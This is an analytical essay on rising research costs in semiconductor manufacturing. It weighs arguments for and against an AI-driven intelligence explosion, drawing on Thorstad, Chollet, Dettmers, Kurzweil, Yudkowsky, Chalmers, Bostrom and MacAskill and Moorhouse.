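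High fixed costs have also driven most companies out of leading-edge manufacturing. About two dozen made the most advanced chips in the early 2000s. In 2014, IBM agreed to pay the American manufacturer GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its loss-making chip factories. GlobalFoundries gave up developing a 7 nm process in 2018 because it did not expect enough customers to justify the investment. Taiwan's UMC made a similar decision and concentrated on older processes, which make chips that still sell well for cars and household appliances.

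TechInsights lists three 2 nm-class processes in high-volume products, one each from TSMC, Samsung and Intel. China's SMIC also makes fairly advanced chips, but export controls keep it from buying EUV machines. TSMC has far more revenue from contract chipmaking than Samsung to pay for its next process. According to Wccftech, TSMC had 70.2 per cent of the world market in the second quarter of 2025 and Samsung had 7.3 per cent, though these shares include older processes.

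### How much research a doubling takes now

A rough calculation can extend the 18-fold rise in research effort by ten years. Between 2014 and 2024, annual R&D spending rose from about $11.5 billion to $16.5 billion at Intel, from about $1.9 billion to $6.4 billion at TSMC, and from about $1.4 billion to $4.7 billion at ASML. Their combined spending rose from roughly $15 billion to $28 billion. Adjusted for the pay of American graduates, which rose by about 40 per cent, their research effort grew by about a third.

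If the whole industry's effort grew at the same rate, it reached about 24 times the 1971 level by 2024. Three companies are a small sample, and much of Intel's research is unrelated to density. The sample excludes Samsung because its accounts combine chip research with work on phones and televisions.

Research effort seems to have grown more slowly since 2014 than before, but growth in density has slowed much more. At Burg and Ausubel's rate, density doubled every 2.75 years, so a doubling at the 1971 level of effort would have taken 2.75 units of research, where one unit is a year of research at that level. At the current rate, a doubling takes ten years at 24 times the 1971 effort, or 240 units, which is almost 90 times as much research. The multiple is about 65 if effort has not grown since 2014, and about 130 if it has kept growing by 6.8 per cent a year, as it did before.

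These numbers depend on two assumptions that could make the decline look too steep. The first is that the density figures are comparable, although Burg and Ausubel measured finished products and the ten-year doubling time comes from companies' own statements about an average chip. The second is that all research aims to increase density, although chipmakers increasingly aim for lower power consumption. N2 uses 30 per cent less power than N3E at the same speed, and customers who run data centres may value that more than a smaller chip. If only half of today's research is about density, and all of it was in 1971, doubling density takes about 44 times as much research as it did then.

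If recent growth is typical of what comes next, the diminishing-returns parameter β must have risen from its pre-2015 value of about 0.2. A few generations of chips are not enough to estimate the new value.

### Transistors may no longer be getting cheaper

Smaller transistors are cheaper only if the price of a processed wafer rises by a smaller percentage than density. From N3E to N2, density rose by about 15 per cent, so the cost per transistor fell only if wafer prices rose by less than that.

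Whether they did is disputed, because TSMC does not publish its prices. News reports in early 2025 put a 2 nm wafer at $30,000. Jones estimates from TSMC's accounts that a 3 nm wafer sold for thousands of dollars less than $20,000, so the reported price would be an increase of more than 50 per cent, and each transistor would cost at least 30 per cent more. He doubts that customers would accept this and expects large buyers to pay less than $30,000. He has some evidence for this, since customers had also told his company to expect 3 nm wafers at $20,000 to $25,000, and the actual price turned out lower.

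But transistors can become more expensive even if a 2 nm wafer costs less than $30,000. If a 3 nm wafer costs $18,000, the cost per transistor rises when a 2 nm wafer costs more than $20,700. N2 can also run 15 per cent faster than N3E at the same power, so a buyer who counts computing operations instead of transistors breaks even at about $23,800. Above that price, hardware price-performance gets worse from one generation to the next unless better chip design makes up the difference.

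Some customers will still pay for higher density. TSMC now has separate plans for two markets. It plans a new process every year for phones and personal computers, where cost matters, and one every two years for AI and other demanding computing, where cost is less important, according to Tom's Hardware. A customer short of electricity may want a more efficient chip even if each transistor costs more.

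### Larger packages and stacked chips

Advanced packaging increases the number of transistors in a processor without making them smaller. A lithography machine can print only a limited area in one exposure, and this reticle limit sets the maximum size of an ordinary chip. TSMC's CoWoS technology, used in Nvidia's H100, gets around the limit by mounting several chips and stacks of memory side by side on a shared base, with short, fast connections between them.

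TSMC (2026) now makes these packages with an area of 5.5 reticles and plans 14 reticles for 2028, enough for about ten large processor chips and 20 stacks of memory. The area would grow 2.5 times in two years, a faster rate than Moore's law. TSMC also plans a 40-reticle system for 2029, which would take up most of a wafer.

For a buyer who needs more computing power in one machine, packaging several chips together can replace shrinking transistors for several years. Each transistor still costs about as much as before, plus the cost of the packaging, because ten chips need about ten times as much silicon and processing as one. The shorter connections save time and energy when chips exchange data, which matters a great deal in AI, but the saving does not double with every generation.

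Stacking chips has a similar limitation. Putting one chip on another doubles the transistors above the same area of circuit board, but the customer still has to buy two chips. TSMC plans to stack one A14 chip on another in 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit of area as in its 2 nm stacks.

Building several layers of transistors on the same piece of silicon could save more, because the layers would share one wafer. Soft Machines describes a 2023 industry roadmap in which manufacturers start placing one transistor on top of another in 2031, roughly doubling density. After that, the roadmap has transistors no longer shrinking, and density grows only by adding layers. Each layer needs its own processing steps, so the cost per transistor will fall by less than the gain in density would suggest, and may not fall at all.

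## The case that rising research costs rule out a rapid acceleration

The rising cost of transistor density has persuaded several writers that AI will not accelerate into a singularity. Thorstad makes the case in the most detail. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made it earlier in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), an article in *MIT Technology Review*. François Chollet, an AI researcher known for the programming library Keras, argued in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that science makes only linear progress from exponentially growing resources, and he returned to the subject in a 2017 essay. Tim Dettmers, a professor who works on running AI models with less hardware, argued from the limits of chips in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do everything people can.

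These writers often run three claims together:

- Progress slows if research effort stays constant.
- Research effort cannot grow for ever.
- Machine researchers would not change this.

Bloom and colleagues' measurements support only the claim about constant effort. The sceptical case also depends on the claim about machine researchers, which has the least evidence.

| | Progress slows at constant effort | Effort cannot grow for ever | Machine researchers would not change this |
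|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | Yes, in nearly every field after a certain point | Yes, because money, energy and materials run short | Yes, although machines would cope better with large bodies of knowledge |
| Allen and Greaves | Yes, in research on the brain | Not part of their argument | Not part of their argument |
| Chollet | Yes, because each researcher achieves less than the one before | Yes, he expects the resources for science to dwindle | Yes, unless the AI gets exponentially growing resources |
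| Dettmers | Yes, because equal gains need exponentially more resources | Yes, he expected physical limits within a year or two | Yes, because little is left to improve |

### Why progress slows at constant effort

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easiest fish are caught first, and the rest take longer to catch. Researchers also make the easy discoveries first, so a fixed number of researchers find less and less over time. Thorstad allows that returns can hold steady or even rise while a field is young.

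He also gives examples from medicine and farming. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. A fortyfold fall in about fifty years means that research productivity halved every nine or ten years, much as it did for chips. Stricter safety rules, rather than a shortage of good ideas, explain part of this decline. In farming, rich countries raised their research spending by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while the growth of crop yields fell by 15 per cent, so each dollar bought about half as much growth.

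Thorstad infers that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement. The size of the decline depends on the diminishing-returns parameter β. A thousandfold increase in ability would cut research productivity only about fourfold if AI research had the β of about 0.2 that chips had before 2015, but a thousandfold if β were 1. The inference therefore needs an estimate of β for AI, which he does not give.

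Allen and Greaves had a different reason to expect a slowdown. They were answering the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected a singularity by 2045. In an extract in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), Kurzweil predicts that the 21st century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the present rate. Allen and Greaves objected that human-level AI needs new software as well as faster chips. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists the ways they thought this software could be developed: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains somehow, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought understanding the brain gets harder as neuroscientists learn more, because every closer look reveals more variation among neurons that has to be explained. They called this the "complexity brake". It differs from the argument that research gets harder because less is left to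 discover.

In a passage reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves accept that a singularity might happen one day but say it is a very long way off. Developers have since built capable AI by training large networks on data, without a detailed understanding of the brain, so slow progress in neuroscience has mattered less than they expected. Their argument also concerns the work people must do before human-level AI exists, and it gives no reason why a machine that reached that level would stop improving.

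To show how quickly returns fall, Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random amount of required effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrived one at a time, with 100 points of effort each, and chose the discoveries that added up to the greatest impact. On average over 100 runs, the first researcher had an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that impact falls exponentially from one researcher to the next, which would explain why exponentially growing resources produce only linear progress.

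In his numbers, total impact grows roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, from 801 with one researcher to 1,111 with two and 1,357 with three. Solving the model mathematically gives the same rule until researchers have found about two thirds of the possible impact. The numbers do not fit an exponential decline, in which each researcher's impact would be lower than the last by the same percentage. The second researcher achieved 61 per cent less than the first, but the third achieved only 21 per cent less than the second.

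Under a square-root rule, each doubling of total effort raises total impact by about 41 per cent. If effort grows exponentially, impact also grows exponentially, at half the rate of effort, until the field runs low on discoveries. Chip research also turned exponentially growing effort into exponential progress, but with a much larger gain for each doubling of effort.

### How long research effort can keep doubling

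Research effort on chips grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so it doubled about every ten years. Suppose a field keeps up this pace, starting with 100,000 researchers in a country with 100 million workers and a labour force that grows by 1 per cent a year.

| Year | Researchers | Labour force | Researchers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100 million | 0.1% |
| 50 | 3.2 million | 164 million | 2% |
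| 78 | 22 million | 217 million | 10% |
| 100 | 102 million | 270 million | 38% |
| 116 | 310 million | 317 million | 98% |

After 116 years, nearly everyone would work in this one field. Recruiting from ten times as many people would delay this limit by only 39 years, the time the researchers' share takes to grow tenfold. Research effort also includes spending on equipment, so it can grow without more researchers, but it then takes up a growing share of the economy.

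The number of scientists has long grown faster than the population. Chollet cites estimates that it doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900 and then grew tenfold in 50 years, a doubling every 15 years. In 2012 he doubted that this pace was continuing.

Progress would slow but not stop when the field ran out of recruits. The research force could still grow by 1 per cent a year along with the labour force. With a β of 0.2, the technology would then improve by 5 per cent a year (1 ÷ 0.2), doubling every 14 years instead of every two. If the research force stopped growing, the technology would still improve, but its growth rate would keep falling.

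A singularity would need far more researchers than steady progress does. In Yudkowsky's example from 1996, each doubling of processor speed takes half as long as the one before. Between 1971 and 2014, each doubling of the transistor count took on average 14 per cent more research than the last. If the same were true in Yudkowsky's example, the tenth doubling would take only about three times as much research as the first, but that research would have to be done in 1.4 days instead of two years. Research effort per day would have to rise about 1,700-fold in less than four years, which is faster than any human workforce could grow.

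### Whether machine researchers would change this

Thorstad replies that running out of easy discoveries is "a feature of problems, not agents". If the easy discoveries are gone, a better researcher will not find them either. He grants that part of the decline in research productivity comes from the time people need to learn their field, and that machines would have an advantage here because they can absorb large amounts of knowledge much faster. But the remaining discoveries would still be harder than the earlier ones.

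His reply supports the claim that a fixed number of machine researchers would make slower and slower progress, but it does not show that their number would stay fixed. If better technology provides more researchers, the outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of the work. The comparison with fishing leaves this out, because catching fish does not produce more anglers.

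The computer scientist Ramez Naam, quoted by the essayist Gwern, gave a numerical example of how difficulty could outpace gains in intelligence. In it, the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, and a team with an intelligence of 1 has built an AI with an intelligence of 2. The AI can solve a design problem twice as hard as the team can, so it can design a mind with an intelligence of √2, or about 1.4, which is only 70 per cent of its own.

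But under the same rule, the team could not have built the AI, because a mind with an intelligence of 2 is four times as hard to design as one with an intelligence of 1. If the team managed it by taking longer or by building on earlier work, the AI could do the same, starting from its own design.

Chollet modelled an AI that rewrites its own code after each discovery. Each discovery helps it find the next one faster, but the gain is a fixed fraction of the previous gain. If that fraction is one half, the gains are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and their sum never exceeds 2. The AI's speed therefore levels off while its discoveries keep getting smaller, so its rate of progress falls toward zero. Chollet adds that exponentially growing computing resources could sustain linear or faster progress, and that progress might be exponential for a while if many big discoveries remained.

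The model rules out an explosion because of its assumption that each gain is smaller than the last by a constant factor, which limits the AI's total gain. The simulation of human researchers does not support this assumption. In the simulation, the gains shrink more and more slowly at first, so the total keeps growing until few discoveries are left.

Chollet's 2017 essay relies more on bottlenecks. In the summary reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet describes the brain as one part of a system that includes the body, other people and culture, and holds that our environment now limits our intelligence. He argues that bottlenecks, diminishing returns and reactions from the surroundings keep self-improving systems to linear or S-shaped growth. His main example is science, where results are used to make further discoveries. In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is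 Not Exponential*, he explains that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

Thorstad borrows a calculation from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues to show how much a bottleneck can limit progress. Suppose a program takes 100 minutes to run, and programmers can speed up only the parts that take 90 of those minutes. Even if those parts become instantaneous, the program still takes ten minutes, so it can never run more than ten times as fast. Improving hardware also involves slow steps, such as mining materials, building factories and generating electricity. He thinks people could speed up many of these steps, but could not make all of them thousands of times faster at short notice.

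This argument is stronger than the one from harder discoveries, because the limit holds however many machine researchers there are. But the limit would only restrict the acceleration, not prevent it. If AI could do nine tenths of the work on a new chip process instantly, a doubling that used to take two years would take about ten weeks. Growth would be ten times as fast, although its rate would then stop rising. The argument therefore depends on how much of the work cannot be sped up, which Thorstad does not estimate.

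### Dettmers's argument from hardware

Dettmers argues in an essay that chips and AI models have little room left for improvement, whoever does the research. (He later disclosed that an AI model had written more than 95 per cent of the text from his dictation.) His first point is that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but data must still travel between the memory and the circuits that use it, and moving it becomes steeply less efficient with distance. Memory therefore takes up most of the area of a modern chip, and adding arithmetic circuits would achieve little.

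According to Dettmers, the performance per dollar of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models, peaked around 2018. Since then, designers have relied on features they can add only once, such as faster memory and shorter number formats. Cutting each number from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 lets a chip handle more numbers at a time, but few bits are left to remove. He expected improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027 as well.

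Dettmers combines this with the claim that equal gains in AI need exponentially more computation. If each gain needs ten times as much computation as the last, the cost per gain stays the same only if a dollar also buys ten times as much computation each time. If hardware stops improving, a gain that costs $1 billion is followed by gains that cost $10 billion and $100 billion. In December 2025 he therefore estimated that this kind of scaling had one or two years left. He argued that a superintelligence could not avoid these costs, because the transformer, the design behind most large AI models, is already close to the physical optimum.

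If he is right, machine researchers would not help much, because there would be few improvements left to find. But others estimate that far more improvement is possible. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the remaining gain from chip technology at about 100-fold (six to seven doublings) with the current approach, and at about a millionfold (twenty doublings) in total if chips approach the minimum energy that physics requires for a computation. For software, it suggests about a trillionfold. These are rough estimates of what is physically possible, and developing the technology might cost more than anyone could pay.

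Dettmers does not calculate how far the transformer is from its optimum. He mentions that Moonshot AI and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, have matched leading models without many resources. Catching up usually takes fewer resources than leading, but their success still fits poorly with his claim that linear gains require exponential resources. He suggests that such companies might build the best model if their research achieves more than scaling does.

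### How the choice of scale affects the result

Whether progress looks linear depends partly on how people measure it. Chollet relied on his general impression that physics did not become 50 times better between 1940 and 1990. He later noted that a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen provides data to support his view. But the understanding of physics has no natural unit, so it is unclear what 50 times better would mean. Even the exponential growth of transistor density, which does have a unit, looks linear when people count doublings.

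Thorstad argues that machine intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware capacity. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but he doubts that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022), who studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and models of underground oil reservoirs. In each case, exponential growth in computation brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence behaves the same way, even exponential growth in intelligence would need hardware capacity to grow faster than exponentially.

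The results for chess and Go use Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points makes a player ten times as likely to win as to lose (leaving aside draws). Each further 400 points multiplies those odds by ten, so a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in the odds of beating a given opponent. Each step up in rating takes several times as much computation as the last, but the results don't show how large a gain in intelligence each step represents, because neither Elo ratings nor the odds of winning measure intelligence directly.

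The choice of scale causes a more serious problem when the scale has a maximum. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that AI research already has diminishing returns, based on scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. According to its figures, yearly spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. The yearly gain on MMLU fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025.

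But no model can score above 100 per cent on MMLU. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gets 25 per cent right and leaves 75 points to gain. At 16.1 points a year, models would gain those 75 points in less than five years. The yearly gains therefore had to shrink at some point, whether or not research was getting harder.

The decline may disappear if progress is measured by the share of errors removed. The language model GPT-3 scored about 44 per cent in 2020. A rise of 16.1 points from that score removes 29 per cent of the errors, while a rise of 3.6 points from 88 per cent removes 30 per cent, so smaller gains in points need not mean slower progress. This measure is also imperfect, because the last few questions may be the hardest and some of the official answers are wrong.

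The spending figures are also too broad. They come mostly from PitchBook and CB Insights, which track investment in companies, and much of that money did not fund the models tested on MMLU. Progress per dollar may still have fallen as spending rose, but MMLU scores cannot establish this. A better study would fix a level of performance and measure how much research it takes to halve the computation needed to reach it.

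El Louadi's second chart shows AI improving smoothly, with no sign of a sudden acceleration. But he calculated the line labelled as observed progress from the growth in training computation, not from measured results. In the formula he used, errors fall smoothly as computation grows, so the line would have been smooth even if the models had suddenly improved.

### The burden of proof

Thorstad does not claim that any of these obstacles makes a singularity physically impossible. He considers the hypothesis improbable from the start because it requires so much growth so quickly, so he thinks its proponents must provide strong evidence for it. According to Harris's *Summary*, a short account of the paper, the hypothesis is that AI would far surpass the most intelligent people within months or years at most. Some proponents whom Thorstad cites envision a machine at least 100 to 1,000 times as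 intelligent as a person. In his view, neither Chalmers nor Bostrom provides the evidence needed, and Bostrom wrongly treats Moore's law as the product of roughly constant effort.

This is a reasonable standard for a forecast of hyperbolic growth, which has rarely lasted long. It is a weaker objection to the forecast that AI will speed up research until it hits a bottleneck. Long exponential growth is also not extraordinary in computing, as Moore's law shows.

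The hypothesis's initial probability also depends on which past cases are relevant. Thorstad's examples of falling research productivity all involve human researchers whose number did not depend on the progress they made. He treats these examples as a good guide to what would happen if machines did the research, but proponents of a singularity do not.

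## How proponents of the singularity have replied

Few proponents deny that improving chips has taken more and more research. Ray Kurzweil disputes that computing will run short of resources. Others argue that the research trend would have been different if researchers had become faster or more numerous as chips improved.

### New technologies and growing budgets

Kurzweil grants that every technology eventually stops improving. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he traced the price-performance of computing through five technologies since about 1900: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He argued that engineers had a reason to develop the next technology whenever one neared its limits, and that Moore's law describes only the fifth. By his count, price-performance doubled every three years before 1950, every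 two years until 1966 and every year by the end of the century.

He regards the rising cost of research as part of the same process. As computing gets cheaper, people find more uses for it and spend more on improving it, so the resources for research grow exponentially too. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he added that better computers are also better design tools. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas computers now work out many of the details of new computers. He expected progress to accelerate further once technology "takes full control of its own progression".

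*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's forecasts, based on exponential growth in computing, that AI will do everything a human being can do by 2029 and that people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with it by 2045. Kurzweil calls the second event the singularity. He expects computing power to reach a certain level by 2045, but the mathematics doesn't single out that year, because an exponential trend never reaches infinity.

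Ilkka Tuomi disputed the trend itself in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002). He argued that Moore's law had never been true as people stated it, because they kept changing what it meant and choosing data to fit. The law first described the number of components on the cheapest chips, then the number on the most complex chips, and by the 1990s the computing power that a fixed sum would buy.

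He found the same looseness in Moore's 1975 breakdown. Moore attributed a 640-fold increase in components to larger chips and finer lines, and a further factor of 100 to cleverness. But the memory chip behind his last data point stored 16,384 bits. Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components, then calculated as if it had 64,000. Using 32,000 would have reduced the factor for cleverness to 50.

Tuomi's explanation of the industry's growth is a bigger problem for Kurzweil. For decades chipmakers could sell almost anything they could make, and the microprocessor let them leave most of the cost of designing complex systems to their customers. Tuomi thought these conditions were unusual and already changing. If so, budgets grew because the market was young, and they need not keep growing. But the number of transistors per chip kept doubling about every two years for another two decades, so either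 the conditions lasted longer than he expected or the trend depended on them less than he thought.

Kurzweil was due to defend his law against Tuomi and the biologist Michael Denton at a conference in 2003, according to KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil debates ‘law of accelerating returns’ with Denton, Tuomi* (2003). He also responded in writing that the data do show exponential growth. That response does not settle how fast the growth is, and the economist Arnold Kling pointed out in *The Pessimist* that doubling times closer to three years than to eighteen months would matter for Kurzweil's forecasts. Over thirty years, computing power grows about a millionfold if it doubles every eighteen months, but only about a thousandfold if it doubles every three years.

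Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates and cites the abilities of language models as a sign that the 2029 prediction is on schedule. Its chart of price-performance shows an increase of more than ten quadrillion times from 1939 to 2023, or a doubling about every year and a half on average. Recent growth appears to be slower. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that computation per dollar for new graphics processors grows by a factor of about 1.35 a year, which doubles it every 2.3 years. Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that the doubling time was one year and falling.

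He therefore needs a sixth technology soon, and he proposes three-dimensional circuits, though these would probably improve density more than they would reduce cost. *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a successor to silicon as conceivable but hardly guaranteed. It considers this possibility a weak reason to expect faster growth, given recent trends and the fairly near limits to computation. A replacement arrived in time in all four earlier transitions, but four cases are too few to establish that one always will.

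### Researchers who run on the chips they improve

Yudkowsky's reply would hold even if no new technology replaced silicon for some time. The people who kept Moore's law going had brains that ran at the same speed in 2014 as in 1971. In his 1996 example, the designers run on the chips they improve, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. On this view, the doubling time was steady because the researchers never sped up, and that record gives no reason to expect it to stay steady if researchers did.

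Yudkowsky's example left out the rising difficulty of the work, but including it at the rate measured before 2014 would not have changed the result much. Each doubling of the transistor count took about 14 per cent more research than the one before, so the second doubling in his table would take 1.14 years instead of one, still far less than the two years of the first.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked more generally about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking a mind gains by using its thinking to make minds larger, faster or better designed. He drew evidence from human evolution as well as Moore's law. Over a few million years, natural selection roughly tripled the size of our ancestors' brains and improved their organization. Yudkowsky argued that evolution did not slow down on the way from apes to people, as it should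 have if each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the last.

This evidence covers only the range up to human intelligence. Selection for intelligence may also have grown stronger once language and tools made it more useful, which would hide a rise in the difficulty of improving it. Yudkowsky presented the returns as an open problem and proposed that each side write down its assumed curves so they could be checked against history.

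One problem with using Moore's law in this way is that parts of chip design did get faster. Designers handed circuit layout, simulation and checking to computers that became vastly more powerful, yet research productivity still fell 18-fold. A proponent can answer that human thinking stayed slow, and that machines would remove this limit. That may be true of design, but faster researchers don't make a furnace or an etching machine in a chip factory run any faster.

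Another problem is that the 1996 example assumed processors that double in speed. Since the mid-2000s, additional transistors have mostly let chips do more things at once. An AI model can use some of this extra capacity to think faster, because its calculations split up well, but much of the gain would go into running more copies side by side. Two researchers who sometimes duplicate each other's work get less done than one who works twice as fast. If λ is ¾, a value Bloom and colleagues tried, the second doubling would take about 1.3 years. So duplication alone would not stop the acceleration either, at least with the chip industry's record up to 2014.

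### Whether smarter designers build proportionately smarter machines

Chalmers argues from intelligence in general, so his argument does not depend on faster chips. His main premise, the proportionality thesis, is that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than they are, that machine can build another 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. A hundred such generations would multiply intelligence almost 14,000-fold. Chalmers has in mind a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

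He also lists what could prevent this. Intelligence may not be able to rise much above the human level, people may be unable to build the first machine that surpasses them, or the gains may shrink from one generation to the next. The ability that grows, such as skill at designing machines, may not improve other abilities. The process may also be possible but not happen, because people or the machines themselves don't want it, or because of a disaster or a lack of resources. His list therefore includes the argument from finite resources, but he considers unwillingness and deliberate prevention more serious obstacles.

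Chalmers answers the objection about diminishing gains mainly with an example. Small differences in design ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. Alan Turing was somewhat more capable than the average person, and his work resulted in the computer, while the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Chalmers therefore expects a gain of 10 per cent in one generation to lead to a gain of more than 10 per cent in the next.

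Thorstad raises two objections to the Turing example. First, it comes from a single moment at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it cannot show that returns are sustained over many generations. Second, it confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have done his work. If one compares only design ability, the example fails because the gap between Turing and an average person was arguably enormous and his machines could not design anything.

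Both objections seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with very little support. But Chalmers could reach his conclusion if the thesis held only approximately, for long enough. Suppose the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is 1 per cent smaller than the one before, so that the gains run 10, 9.9, 9.8 per cent and so on. Intelligence then levels off at about 17,000 times its starting point. If each gain is instead 10 per cent smaller than the one before, intelligence levels off at about 2.7 times its starting point. Diminishing returns could produce either outcome, and neither author has an estimate of how fast returns would diminish. Like Good's argument, the thesis leaves out how long each generation takes, so it does not imply a rising growth rate.

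### Design effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) deals with the speed directly, through a formula:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant and the machine contributes effort in proportion to its own intelligence, growth is exponential. The growth rate rises only if recalcitrance falls.

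Bostrom thought it might, and used Moore's law to illustrate how. Suppose a roughly constant human effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months. Each doubling adds twice as many units as the one before for the same effort, so recalcitrance halves every time capacity doubles. Now let the machine contribute to its own design, starting with as much effort as its human developers and contributing more as its intelligence *I* rises:

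rate of improvement = k × *I* × (1 + *I*)

Here k is the growth rate that people achieve alone, and the 1 in the brackets represents their constant effort. If *I* starts at 1, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months, as mentioned earlier. In those 18 months, people alone would have doubled it once.

Thorstad replies that Bostrom has the history wrong. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold rather than staying constant, and exponential growth in hardware has brought only linear gains on many tasks, so intelligence did not double every 18 months. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, in which case Bostrom's model would not even produce exponential growth.

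He is right that effort was not constant, but correcting for this weakens the argument less than he thinks. Recalcitrance, by his own definition, is effort per unit gained. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors per chip rose about three-million-fold, and so did the number added each year, while effort rose 18-fold. The effort per added transistor therefore fell by a factor of about 170,000. Recalcitrance rose only if it is measured as effort per doubling, and DeLong found the same ambiguity in the study by Bloom and colleagues. With the corrected figures and capacity measured in transistors, Bostrom's machine would improve at a rate proportional to roughly *I* to the power 1.8 instead of *I* squared. Any power above 1 still leads to infinity at a finite date, so the correction only delays that date.

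Thorstad's conclusion thus depends on his other point, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, and the machine's effort depends on its intelligence alone, growth does slow down. But optimization power includes the number of designers as well as their quality. Twice as much hardware can run twice as many copies of a machine, so total effort can double even if no copy gets much smarter. The figures since 2014 support Thorstad better, because doubling density now takes far more research than it did when growth followed the old trend.

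Bostrom also gives reasons for low recalcitrance that do not depend on Moore's law. Once engineers could simulate a human brain on a computer, they might quickly find ways to simplify the simulation. An AI could also absorb a huge library or run on much more hardware. Thorstad accepts that such improvements are plausible and might come quickly at first, but he notes that Bostrom himself expects returns on brain simulation to diminish soon. He adds that people already have the Library of Congress, and it has helped them only to a limited extent. Bostrom's two other suggestions, a single decisive insight in software and a shift to a more general kind of reasoning, seem to Thorstad to restate the hope that an explosion will occur.

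This part of the criticism succeeds, because Bostrom describes ways AI could improve quickly but provides almost no evidence that the improvements would continue long enough to reach superintelligence. His formula is still useful because it accounts for growth in both effort and difficulty, while Thorstad mostly discusses difficulty.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse make that calculation with estimates from Bloom and colleagues. They accept that research gets harder and that researchers duplicate one another's work. They argue that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in ten years, which is a more limited claim than the singularity hypothesis. They measure progress by economy-wide total factor productivity, which grows by about 1.25 per cent a year in their model, or about 3.5-fold over a century.

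Growth ten times as fast would need much more than ten times the research. With λ at ¾, it takes 21.5 times as many researchers to get ten times as much done at once. The work also gets harder over time. The paper uses a diminishing-returns parameter β of 2.4 for the economy, against about 0.2 for chips before 2015, although an economy's productivity and a transistor count are hardly comparable units. To sustain the faster growth, research effort has to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of the usual 4, a factor of 29 over ten years. The two factors multiply to about 620. In the paper's numerical calculation, effort would have to double roughly every year, or increase about 1,000-fold over the decade.

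For the supply, they start from the point at which AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers together. They estimate that AI companies can run the same model about ten times more cheaply each year, and that computing capacity for running models grows 2.5-fold. Together these trends would allow 25 times as many AI researchers every year. (The authors also describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort, but that compares growth of 2,400 per cent a year with 4 per cent and is unrelated to the 600-fold requirement.)

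| | Growth per year | Increase over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Needed if thinking is the only input | about 2-fold | 600 to 1,000 |
| Needed with the authors' allowance for physical work | 2.5-fold | 10,000 |
| Supply, conservative scenario | 5-fold | 10 million |
| Supply, aggressive scenario | 25-fold | 100 trillion |

In the conservative scenario, companies stop increasing the computation used to train models, AI does not speed up software research, and efficiency and capacity grow more slowly than they do now. Even so, the supply is a thousand times the higher requirement, and the model without physical limits yields more than 300 years of progress in the decade.

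The margin is so large that errors in the growth rates matter little. The argument for the tenfold yearly fall in running costs contains one such error. The paper assumes that doubling the effective computation used in training, which includes the gains from better algorithms, halves the cost of running a model of given ability, but its own footnote derives that effective computation must grow fourfold to halve that cost. Running costs would then fall about threefold a year, and the number of AI researchers would grow 8-fold a year instead of 25-fold, which is still almost a billionfold over ten years.

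The other evidence for the tenfold figure is the falling price of using language models. In late 2022, processing a million tokens (word fragments) with GPT-3.5 cost $20. Less than three years later, a model with a better score on the MMLU test did it for about four cents. But GPT-3.5 was far from able to replace a researcher, and costs may fall more slowly for the most demanding abilities. A model that matches another on a multiple-choice test may also be worse at work that the test doesn't cover.

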